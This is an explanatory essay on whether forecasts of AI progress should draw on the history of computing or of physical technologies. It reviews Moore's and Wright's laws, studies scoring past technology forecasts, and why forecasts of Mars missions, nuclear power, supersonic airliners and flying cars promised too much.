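# Computing or physical technology: choosing the reference class for forecasts of AI progress

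## What are the two patterns, and why is it unclear which one AI belongs to?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) mostly want to know when AI systems will match humans at a wide range of work, and when the economy will change as a result. Many of them look for guidance to earlier technologies, which have followed two patterns. Computers and communications improved fast for decades, and long-range forecasts about them were often right or too cautious. Space travel, nuclear power, transport and household robots improved slowly or stalled, and most long-range forecasts about them were too optimistic.

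AI could follow either pattern. It is software, and software has so far advanced along with computers. But it also depends on chips, very large data centers and a great deal of electricity, and much of the work people hope it will do consists of making and moving physical things.

### Reference classes and the outside view

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can help predict it. A forecast based on those outcomes is called an outside view, while one based on the details of the case itself is called an inside view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the terms with Amos Tversky, illustrated them with the example of writing a school textbook.

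In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes leading a team in Israel in the 1970s that was designing a course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft of the book would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had already known this when he guessed about two years, like everyone else, and the book ended up taking eight years.

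Kahneman calls that close match a fluke. His more general argument for the outside view is that past cases supply a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case. The result should be roughly right if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Fox had an obvious class, since other teams had written curricula from scratch. The choice is less obvious for AI because microprocessors and power stations both resemble it in some respects, and choosing among several classes that fit is hard.

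### The computing-like and physical-technology patterns

In the computing-like pattern, technology improves quickly, steadily and exponentially, meaning that performance grows by about the same percentage each year, and long-range forecasts have often been right or too cautious. The standard example is the microchip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later led the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled in a year and expected the trend to continue. He revised the doubling time to two years in 1975. Smaller transistors also made computers faster and computation cheaper. Hard drives improved exponentially too, although they rely on different physics, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?*. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of a hundred likely innovations. Albright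 (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that reviewers judged about 80% of its computing and communications forecasts correct, compared with fewer than half of the whole list.

In the physical-technology pattern, cost and performance improve slowly or stall, and long-range forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. Vaclav Smil's *Moore's Curse*, in IEEE Spectrum, gives typical rates of improvement. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, the efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5% a year during the 20th century, and the energy needed to make a ton of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Some technologies advanced quickly and then stopped. The speed of intercontinental travel rose by 5.6% a year, from 35 km/h on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 of 1958, but airliners have barely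 gained speed since. Anyone extending that trend from 1958 would have expected passengers to fly at roughly 8,700 km/h by 2000. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) describes the same error in the Hudson Institute's work. A writer in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in transport, materials and drugs would have expected far more progress than occurred. Only in electronics would this method have underestimated progress.

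Each pattern links how fast a technology improves to how accurately people forecast it, but the two need not go together. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) took cost data for 62 technologies and, for successive past dates, forecast later costs using only the data from before each date. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the products whose costs they predicted best. A technology that improves slowly can be easy to forecast by extending its trend. Forecasts go wrong when people expect a sudden improvement on the trend, or when the trend itself breaks, as it did for airliners.

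Nagy and colleagues also found that information technologies improve along the same kind of curve as other technologies, only faster. So technologies may form a single range, with computing at the fast end, rather than two distinct kinds.

### Improvement rates, Moore's law and Wright's law

The improvement rate, r, is the yearly percentage change in a technology's performance per unit of cost. It converts to a doubling time as follows:

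doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At 40% a year, performance per dollar doubles in about 2 years. At 10% it doubles in about 7 years, and at 2% in 35. After 20 years, it is about 840 times higher at the 40% rate, nearly 7 times higher at 10%, and one and a half times higher at 2%. Not all published rates use the same convention. Smil equates a doubling every 18 months with growth of 46% a year, which is the rate under continuous compounding. The formula above gives 59% for the same doubling time.

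Moore's original observation concerned components on a chip. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that any given technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, by a constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond write it as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(t) is the cost of one unit after t years and μ is the rate of change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. Real costs wander around this line. Farmer and Lafond treat each year's surprise as permanent, so that surprises accumulate and a forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches.

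Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building airplanes in 1936. It relates cost to experience, and the calendar plays no part in it:

p = p(1) · Q^(−w)

Here Q is cumulative production (all the units ever made), p(1) is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

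The two laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, because it then doubles at regular intervals. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly this way for almost every technology in their data, and the laws performed nearly equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reached a similar result with 51 products.

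They give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. For the technology with a w of 0.32, cost falls by about 10% a year if cumulative production grows by 40% a year, but by only about 1.5% if it grows by 5%. The slower rate is typical of Smil's slow industries, even though producers learn just as much from each doubling. Under Moore's law, cost would fall at the same rate in both cases, because it depends only on time. The difference matters for AI because companies have been expanding its inputs very quickly, and a forecaster has to decide how fast AI would improve if they stopped. Past data offer limited help, partly because production has usually grown so smoothly and partly because lower costs can themselves increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

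### The layers of AI

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, described AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 as "a five-layer cake". Quartz (2026) listed the layers as energy, chips and computing infrastructure, cloud data centers, AI models and applications, and remarked that Huang had made a technology story sound like one about construction. The idea of layers is useful to forecasters, though Huang has reason to stress construction because Nvidia profits from it. The relevant layers for comparing AI with past technologies are algorithms, chips, data centers, electricity and deployment.

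Algorithms are the methods that developers use to train and run AI models. They consist of ideas and code, which cost almost nothing to copy, and they have improved even faster than chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at the institute Epoch AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute (computation) each year to reach the same capability, which means that efficiency doubles in under five months. But algorithmic progress also depends on physical technology, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of spending on compute. If they are right, a slowdown in building would also slow algorithmic progress.

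Chips are the original example of the computing-like pattern, but the factories that make the most advanced ones are construction projects that each cost billions of dollars and take years to complete.

Data centers are buildings full of servers, the computers that train and run AI models. Servers are standard products that a company can install by the thousand, which favors the computing-like pattern. But the building needs land, cooling, a grid connection and local government approval. In September 2026, Martucci reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, threatened even projects backed by large technology companies. Two months later, Wilden (2026) reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that the analytics firm Orennia estimated that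 191 gigawatts of planned US capacity faced new risk after the midterm elections. That capacity may still be built, but memory chips do not face obstacles of this kind.

Electricity could follow either pattern, depending on how companies generate it. Farmer and Lafond compared three sources. The price of coal in the United States has fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend. The cost of nuclear power rose by a factor of two or three, and for several decades official and expert forecasts in the US were too low by a factor of about three. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper every year since 1980. They are a physical technology, so fast progress is not limited to computing. But solar power for data centers may not become cheaper as quickly as the modules, because the rest of a solar installation has become cheaper more slowly.

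Deployment is the use of AI at work. Office workers can use AI on computers they already have, which favors a fast spread, but firms still have to reorganize jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes. On farms, roads and building sites, AI also needs machines that can sense and move. Manufacturers might make these robots in huge numbers, as they do phones, and learn quickly from the experience, but the robots might just as well improve by the few percent a year that Smil found for cars and turbines.

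### Two milestones

A question such as "when will advanced AI arrive?" can refer to either of two events. The software milestone is reached when an AI system can do a stated range of work that needs only a computer, such as programming, accounting or legal research. The physical milestone is reached when AI has changed production in the physical economy by a stated amount, such as doubling the yearly output of new housing.

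The common term "transformative AI" has elements of both patterns. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His main definition is based on effects, and covers AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A second, more detailed definition is based on abilities. One way to meet it is for AI systems to be able to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. Karnofsky thought that such AI would probably meet the main definition too, but noted that neither definition implies the other. Doing those jobs would also take more than software, because many of them consist of growing food, driving or building.

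The intended scale is easy to underrate. Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. He also wrote that an impact of this size might be more or less "locked in" well before anyone could observe it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. A forecast of the physical milestone therefore needs a threshold that someone could later check, such as a level of output or a rate of economic growth.

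The software milestone depends on algorithms, chips, data centers and electricity. The physical milestone depends on all of these and on deployment outside the office. A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect the software milestone within a few years, based on the history of computing, and the physical milestone decades later, based on the history of transport and energy. But the gap could be short if AI systems that have passed the software milestone are good at designing robots and running factories.

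## Did forecasts of computing really do better than forecasts of physical technology?

The idea that forecasters do better with computing comes mainly from two studies in which experts checked old forecasts against what had happened. Researchers who scored larger collections of forecasts found a weaker difference or did not look for one. They also used different rules for what counts as a correct forecast, and those rules greatly affect the result.

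### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The older of the two is Albright's review of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true received a 1 if they were truly remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that the event had not happened yet, a 4 that the forecast was wrong, and a 5 that the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the hundred forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

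This test is stricter than it looks, because a forecast that seven judges scored 2 and the eighth scored 3 would fail with an average of 2.125. To pass despite that 3, it needed at least one other judge to find it remarkable. The scores therefore partly measure how impressed the judges were, and three decades of rapid progress in computing may have made them easier to impress with computing forecasts. Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computing or communications: cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. The fourth was about uses of lasers.

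Computing and communications scored 80%, while none of the other eight fields scored above 50%. But those eight are not all physical technology. They include aerospace, defense, materials, and infrastructure and transportation, but also health, lifestyle, the environment, and biotechnology and agriculture. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation. Albright therefore compared computing with all the other fields, rather than with physical technology alone.

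The samples are also small. A hundred forecasts in nine fields make about 11 per field, so a score of 80% could rest on only eight or nine correct forecasts. If the computing field held ten forecasts and eight were right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. If the 45 successes had been spread at random over the hundred forecasts, a given field of ten would have scored eight or more about 2% of the time, but at least one of nine such fields would have done so nearly a fifth of the time. For a field of twenty with sixteen right, the interval narrows to 58–92%, and the probability of a given field doing so well by chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. The result is strong if the field was large and only suggestive if it was small. In its favor, Moore's law gave people a reason to single out computing before they saw the scores.

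Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true. If so, they were somewhat overconfident even about computing and far more so about the rest.

### Military forecasts for 2020

A later study of different forecasts also provides evidence for the gap. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the technology of ground warfare in 2020. The statements came from works of the 1990s and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army project, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti removed the original caveats, so a forecast that a weapon might be available if research went well became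 a forecast that it would be available.

Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements in their own areas of expertise, producing 637 ratings. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built a system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into operational use, even experimentally. Raters could give partial credit, but 71 of the 81 statements received a final score of 0 or 1. Where the raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the raters who knew the field best.

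The average score was 0.76. It varied by category as follows, with the number of statements counted from the study's appendix.

| Category | Group | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons for visible targets | Physical | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | Physical | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | Physical | 19 | 0.66 |
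| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | Information | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | Information | 16 | 0.81 |

Kott and Perconti reported an average score of 0.87 for the information group and 0.65 for the physical group. To test the difference, they first counted every score of 0.5 or more as correct, which gave 36 of 38 information forecasts and 30 of 43 physical ones. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times if the groups were equally predictable (P = 0.0044). When they counted only scores above 0.5, the figures were 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the result was weaker but still significant (P = 0.035). On that stricter count, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 40 percentage points, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

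Some forecasts in each group could belong in the other. The cyber and electronic category includes hardware with physical effects: an electromagnetic pulse weapon, a microwave weapon, a radio-frequency weapon and a jammer powerful enough to destroy electronics. If these scored as well as the rest of their category, moving them to the physical group would narrow the gap from 0.22 to about 0.19. The physical group includes automatic target recognition, which is largely a computing problem. It also includes two pairs of contradictory forecasts, one on laser weapons and one on electromagnetic guns, so at least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong. Dropping all four would raise the physical average by only a few hundredths.

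The significance test also treats the 81 forecasts as independent, although some came from the same author and rested on the same view of the future. The study appeared in 2018, so the raters made their judgments before 2020 and may have missed a few technologies that arrived later.

None of this removes the gap, but about two-thirds of the physical forecasts came true under this rule (a score of 0.65), which does not fit the idea that long-range forecasts of physical technology are mostly wrong. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a short paper for the NATO Defense College, again put overall accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. The higher figures come from easier tests. In the 2018 study, accuracy was 81% if half-right forecasts counted as correct, and 89% if a forecast only had to point to a line of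 research that was still active and had made progress.

### Larger collections of forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored a broader collection of forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Her team at the analytics firm Bryce Space and Technology extracted forecasts with horizons of ten years or more from 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. Forecasts succeeded in 47 of 128 cases for technology (37%) and 10 of 32 for energy (31%). A difference that small could easily be chance, and it has little bearing on whether computing forecasts did better than physical ones, because the technology category includes both computers and spacecraft.

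The scores for individual documents are more informative. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extrapolated quantitative trends, had the best record of any document with more than a handful of forecasts, with 19 of 28 correct (68%). A second NASA report on space technology scored 41%. Kahn and Wiener's book got 12 of 32 (37.5%), and a 1964 RAND Corporation study by Gordon and Helmer, which relied on expert opinion, got 11 of 61 (18%). The score for *Outlook for Space* is surprising because space is a standard example of a field where forecasters promised too much. But that score depended heavily on the scorers' judgment. Mullins reports that 79% of the document's forecasts needed a moderate amount of interpretation, compared with 37% across the whole collection.

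An earlier project by the same firm, sometimes cited as evidence against a gap, may have been too small to detect one. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. The field of technology was not one of the two. They also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project had verified 310 forecasts. A sample of that size, divided among many technologies, could miss a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

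The good score for robots complicates the contrast between computing and physical technology. If computing forecasts do well because computing is not physical, forecasts about robots should do badly, and household robots are usually among the examples of failure. Robot forecasts may have scored well because most of the forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Kott and Perconti note that horizons of more than 20 years were so rare that at least one study, by Fye and colleagues, discarded them as outliers. A forecaster may be able to predict what a laboratory robot will do in three years without knowing when people will have robots at home.

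### How the scoring rules change the result

Scores from these studies range from 14% for the long-term forecasts of Fye and colleagues to 76% for the military forecasts. Military forecasters are unlikely to have been five times as good, so much of the difference probably comes from the studies' scoring rules.

Mullins counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Fye and colleagues used the same window. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology was ready by the deadline, and Albright's judges considered whether the innovation had appeared by the end of the century.

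The two kinds of rule treat early arrivals differently. If a 1967 forecast said an innovation would arrive in 2000, the 30% rule counts the forecast as a success if the innovation arrived between about 1990 and 2010. The forecast would fail as too cautious if the innovation arrived in 1980, but pass if it arrived in 2005. A deadline rule would reverse both results, because it counts any arrival by 2000 as a success.

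Technologies that improve quickly often arrive ahead of schedule, and a deadline rule counts a forecast as correct even if the technology arrived 20 years earlier than predicted. The two studies that found a clear gap between computing and physical forecasts both used something close to a deadline rule. Their results may therefore be better evidence that computing improved quickly, which nobody disputes, than that it was predictable. A timing window would separate the two explanations, but no one has applied one to computing and physical forecasts from the same long-range collection and reported the results side by side.

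One problem with the window is that it grows with the forecast's horizon, from 3 years on either side for a ten-year forecast to 10 years on either side for a 33-year forecast. This may be why Mullins found almost no decline in the success rate at longer horizons: 34% of ten-year forecasts succeeded, compared with 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of those for longer periods. In the data of Fye and colleagues, by contrast, the success rate fell from about 38% for horizons of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones.

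Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early. This does not contradict the view that most forecasts of physical technology promised too much, because a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. The analysis covered 236 of the 423 forecasts. Most of the rest had not come true, and those are the forecasts most likely to have been too optimistic.

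None of the studies counts technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, which Kott and Perconti call perhaps the most profound limitation of their work. A list of forecasts with a hit rate of 80% can still leave out the most important development in its field. This limitation could matter most for computing. The US Army's STAR 21 study, for example, missed the extraordinary growth in the number of personal computers connected to the internet.

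### Vague wording and modest targets

Computing forecasts might have scored well because their wording was loose. Kahn and Wiener expected "pervasive business use of computers" but did not say how many businesses or for what purpose. A judge could have counted the forecast as correct in almost any outcome where computers became common. Their forecast of human hibernation for hours or days left much less room for interpretation.

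But vagueness did not always help. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's judges agreed least about ambiguous forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, and a forecast that splits the judges is unlikely to average 2. One of the best-rated forecasts, on satellite broadcasts to home receivers, was also among the clearest. In Mullins's collection, the Gordon and Helmer study was among those with the most forecasts that needed a lot of interpretation, and it had one of the worst scores. Loose wording makes every score less reliable, but there is little sign that it produced the gap between computing and physical technology forecasts.

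A more serious possibility is that the computing forecasts had modest targets. One of the military forecasts, from O'Hanlon's 2000 book, was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield by 2020. Another was that soldiers' helmets would carry cameras. Some of the vehicle forecasts were for an armored exoskeleton, a combat vehicle that moves close to the terrain without touching the ground, and a crewed vehicle that an airframe can lift and carry for more than 1,500 km. The physical group also had easy targets, such as precision-guided mortar rounds, but its ambitious ones required machines that nobody had built. If forecasters set harder targets for physical technology, those forecasts could score worse even if physical technology is no harder to predict.

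Testing this requires a measure of how difficult each forecast was, and such measures are rare. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the nonfiction of three science fiction writers. Arb graded the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient prediction with no trend to go on. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time over horizons of 30 years or more, and Robert Heinlein about 35% of the time. Arb did not separate computing from physical technology, but two forecasts about Mars show how much ambition matters within the same field. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed there by 2014. Clarke's more ambitious 1949 forecast, that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983, was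 wrong.

Scores also depend on who does the scoring. Arb originally accepted Heinlein's prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, partly because planes have autopilots, but agreed to change the score after a reader objected. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to score predictions from an article by Asimov. The model matched Arb's score on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had identified, even though Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer together. Disagreement on that scale could create a gap of 20 or 30 points if the scorers were more generous toward one field, but not by itself.

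### Extrapolated trends and imagined inventions

The remaining explanation is that computing forecasters had trends to extrapolate. Albright argues that by 1967 anyone could see that the technologies behind computing and communications were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. Forecasters could extend those trends and ask what would become affordable. Human hibernation had no such trend, so forecasters had to imagine the invention and guess a date.

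If this is right, forecasts of physical technology should also do well when they follow a trend, and there is some evidence that they do. In an article for War on the Rocks, Kott described a composite measure of the performance of direct-fire weapons that had followed a regular growth trend for 700 years. *Outlook for Space* scored 68% by extrapolating trends in a physical field. More generally, Mullins found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those from expert opinion. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage in their earlier data. Quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen, although the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually.

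The evidence from Mullins is weaker than the percentages suggest, however. Only three documents used quantitative trends, and half of their 38 successes came from *Outlook for Space*. Of the other 52 forecasts using the method, 19 succeeded, or 37%, barely above the 35% for the whole collection. The poor result for expert opinion comes almost entirely from the Gordon and Helmer study. The comparison of methods is therefore largely a comparison of two documents, and the statistical test overstates the certainty of the result because it treats every forecast as independent evidence.

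Even so, the trend explanation accounts for more of the findings than a simple division between computing and physical technology does. It fits the high score for NASA's extrapolations and the cost data of Nagy and colleagues, in which beer and aluminum were among the easiest products to forecast. It also fits the failed forecasts in both groups that had no trend behind them. But it doesn't address whether a trend will last, as the computing trends of 1967 did and the trend in airliner speed did not.

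### Forecasts of a component and forecasts of its use

A trend in a component, such as the cost of a calculation, is not enough to predict what people will do with it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, has long based forecasts on exponential progress in computing, and in 1999 he published predictions for 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky summarizes how others later scored them. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, 52% were plainly false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

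Kurzweil's record suggests that forecasts about computing are not reliable as a class. Computers did become far more powerful between 1999 and 2019, but he wrongly expected that by then self-driving cars would be everywhere, virtual reality would be fully realistic, and there would be effective aids for blindness and deafness. Besides computing power, each of these required someone to solve problems in perception or medicine, make a product that worked outside the laboratory, and persuade people to use it. Kurzweil was also wrong about some components, expecting carbon nanotubes to replace conventional transistors.

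The futurist Patrick Dixon made a smaller mistake of the same kind in 1998. Phone lines were getting cheaper, so he expected homes to have many of them by 2005. Communication kept getting cheaper, but people spent the savings on mobile phones and broadband.

Kahn and Wiener's correct forecasts included uses of computing as well as components, so forecasts of use can succeed. But their forecasts of use were broad, and many different products could have fulfilled them. Businesses could have made pervasive use of computers through mainframes, personal computers or services over a network, whereas only a car that drives itself can fulfill a forecast of self-driving cars.

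Forecasts of computing have therefore done best on the cost and performance of components, such as how much computation a dollar will buy in ten years, and on broad statements about how components will be used. Their record gives less reason to trust a forecast of when a system will do a particular job. That includes forecasts of when AI will be able to do all of an accountant's work, even though accounting needs only a computer.

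## Why did forecasts of space travel, energy and transport promise too much?

Forecasts of physical technology have failed for different reasons, only some of which could affect AI. Examples include NASA's plans after the Apollo program, official forecasts of US nuclear capacity, and the expectation that people would travel in supersonic airliners or flying cars.

### Mars after Apollo

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, a committee led by Vice President Spiro Agnew, gave President Nixon its proposals for the US space program. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years and recommended doing so before the end of the century.

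The committee set out what NASA could do at different levels of funding. An expedition could leave in 1981 if technology were the only limit, but the committee rejected that schedule as unaffordable. If NASA's budget rose from $4 billion to $8–10 billion by 1980, the expedition could leave in the mid-1980s. If the budget rose more slowly, to a peak of nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s, the expedition could leave in 1986. That slower plan also called for a reusable shuttle and a space station to be ready in 1977.

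No one has flown to Mars. The shuttle first flew in 1981, and the first long-term crew of the International Space Station arrived in 2000. Space travel fell short of the forecasts mainly for lack of money. According to Space Daily, NASA's budget had peaked in 1966 and was already falling because the war in Southeast Asia and domestic programs competed for the same funds. NASA spent about $5 billion in 1980, or a little over $2 billion in 1969 prices.

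The committee had also described a program costing $2–3 billion a year, in which NASA would stop flying astronauts after the remaining Apollo missions. That is close to what happened. No American went into space between July 1975 and April 1981, although NASA still developed the shuttle. The committee was roughly right about what a small budget would buy, but wrong to think that much larger budgets were possible.

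Even with more money, medical or engineering problems might have ruled out a Mars trip in the 1980s. The round trip would have taken 500 to 600 days, and by 1969 no one had spent more than 14 days in space. The longest single spaceflight, which ended in 1995, lasted 437 days.

### Nuclear capacity in 2000

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the US, forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The US Energy Information Administration later reported that the actual figure was about 97.5 GW, from 104 reactors.

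Official expectations fell during the 1970s but remained far too high. In the table below, the 1974 forecast comes from Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, the 1975 forecast from a report by ORNL, a government laboratory, and the 1979 forecast from the GAO, Congress's auditor.

| Date of forecast | US nuclear capacity expected in 2000 (GW) | Multiple of the actual figure |
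|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 825–1,500 | 8–15 |
| 1974 | 850–1,400 | 9–14 |
| 1975 (low estimate) | 625 | 6 |
| 1979 (before the Three Mile Island accident) | 340 | 3.5 |

Later forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980 were less accurate than the earliest one. Goodman and Krymm list estimates of 40 GW in 1962, 95 GW in 1966, 151 GW in 1971 and 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, so the 1962 estimate was about 12 GW too low, while the 1974 estimate was nearly double the actual figure. The estimates had risen during a boom from 1965 to 1973, when utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year. Utilities later cancelled many of these orders.

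Weak demand explains a large part of the error for 2000. Before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters expected electricity use to keep growing by 7–8% a year for the rest of the century. At 7.5%, it would have grown 7.6-fold between 1972 and 2000, but it only slightly more than doubled. If the AEC assumed the usual growth rate, weak demand alone would have made its 1972 forecast about 3.5 times too high. The forecast was 8 to 15 times too high, so nuclear power's share of the market would then have been 2.4 to 4.4 times smaller than the AEC expected.

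Rising construction costs account for much of that smaller share. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), the industry committed itself to large reactors before anyone had finished one, and later had to make expensive changes to existing plants. Construction times grew from 7 years in 1971 to 12 years in 1980. This roughly doubled the final cost of a plant, according to a book chapter quoted in Peter McCluskey's review *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) on his blog Bayesian Investor. The chapter blames regulators for much of the delay. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules, but the decline had already begun. Utilities never completed any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

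American regulation does not fully explain the error either, because the AEC's forecast for the rest of the world was nearly as far off. In 1974 the AEC forecast 1,600 to 2,550 GW of nuclear capacity outside the US in 2000, which was 6 to 10 times the actual figure of about 250 GW. The other countries had their own regulators, and some of their governments strongly supported nuclear power.

### Supersonic airliners and flying cars

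In June 1963 President Kennedy called for a commercially successful supersonic airliner. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, planners thought it would fly at three times the speed of sound. The government offered to pay three-quarters of the development costs and expected to get its money back once the planes were in service. Officials thought airlines would buy about 500 by 1990. But Congress ended the program in March 1971, before the manufacturers had completed a prototype. Britain and France produced a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

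Supersonic planes were expensive to run because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Concorde burned nearly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It also made a sonic boom, and in 1973 the US banned civilian supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many routes. The research organization IDA notes that noise rules affect the design of the airframe and engines, and that uncertainty about future rules may discourage investors. Demand was also weak because most passengers preferred lower fares to shorter flights.

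Flying cars failed for a different mixture of reasons. Kay recalls that Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list included personal flying platforms. Working vehicles already existed by then. The engineer J. Storrs Hall describes a 1933 aircraft that could land vertically, fold its rotor blades and drive on the street. But the US has only about 200,000 airplanes, compared with nearly 300 million cars. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall argues that no technological or economic obstacle prevents people from having flying cars today, although he accepts that they would require a completely new air traffic system.

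Reviewers of his book disagree about the obstacles to flying cars. Seliger (2020), in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, replies that flying is difficult, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. McCluskey thinks lawsuits were the biggest problem, because liability claims largely shut down the small-aircraft industry around 1980. But he doubts that nearly as many people could learn to fly as to drive, and concludes that flying cars should be about as common as motorcycles. On that view, better laws would have produced a modest industry but not a flying car for every family.

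### Which of these causes could affect AI?

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each cause contributed.

| Cause | Mars expedition | Nuclear power | Supersonic airliners | Flying cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy needed per unit of service | Little | Little | Much | Some |
| Physical limits | Unclear | Little | Much | Some |
| Safety and noise rules, lawsuits | Little | Much | Much | Much |
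| Weak demand | Some | Much | Much | Disputed |
| Lost funding | Much | Some | Much | Little |
| Rising construction cost | Unclear | Much | Some | Some |

In three of these cases the technology worked. Reactors were generating electricity in the 1950s, Concorde first flew in 1969, and flying cars existed before the Second World War. The forecasts failed because people built or bought far fewer of these machines than expected. Only the Mars expedition required an ability that nobody has demonstrated. These failures are therefore mostly a reason to doubt forecasts of the physical milestone. They give less reason to doubt that AI will reach the software milestone, except where that depends on large construction projects.

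A loss of funding could delay either milestone. NASA depended on one customer, the US government, which had less reason to pay after it won the race to the Moon. AI companies have many customers and compete with one another, so no single decision could end their funding. But they rely on investors to pay for chips and buildings before the revenue arrives, and many investors could lose confidence at the same time.

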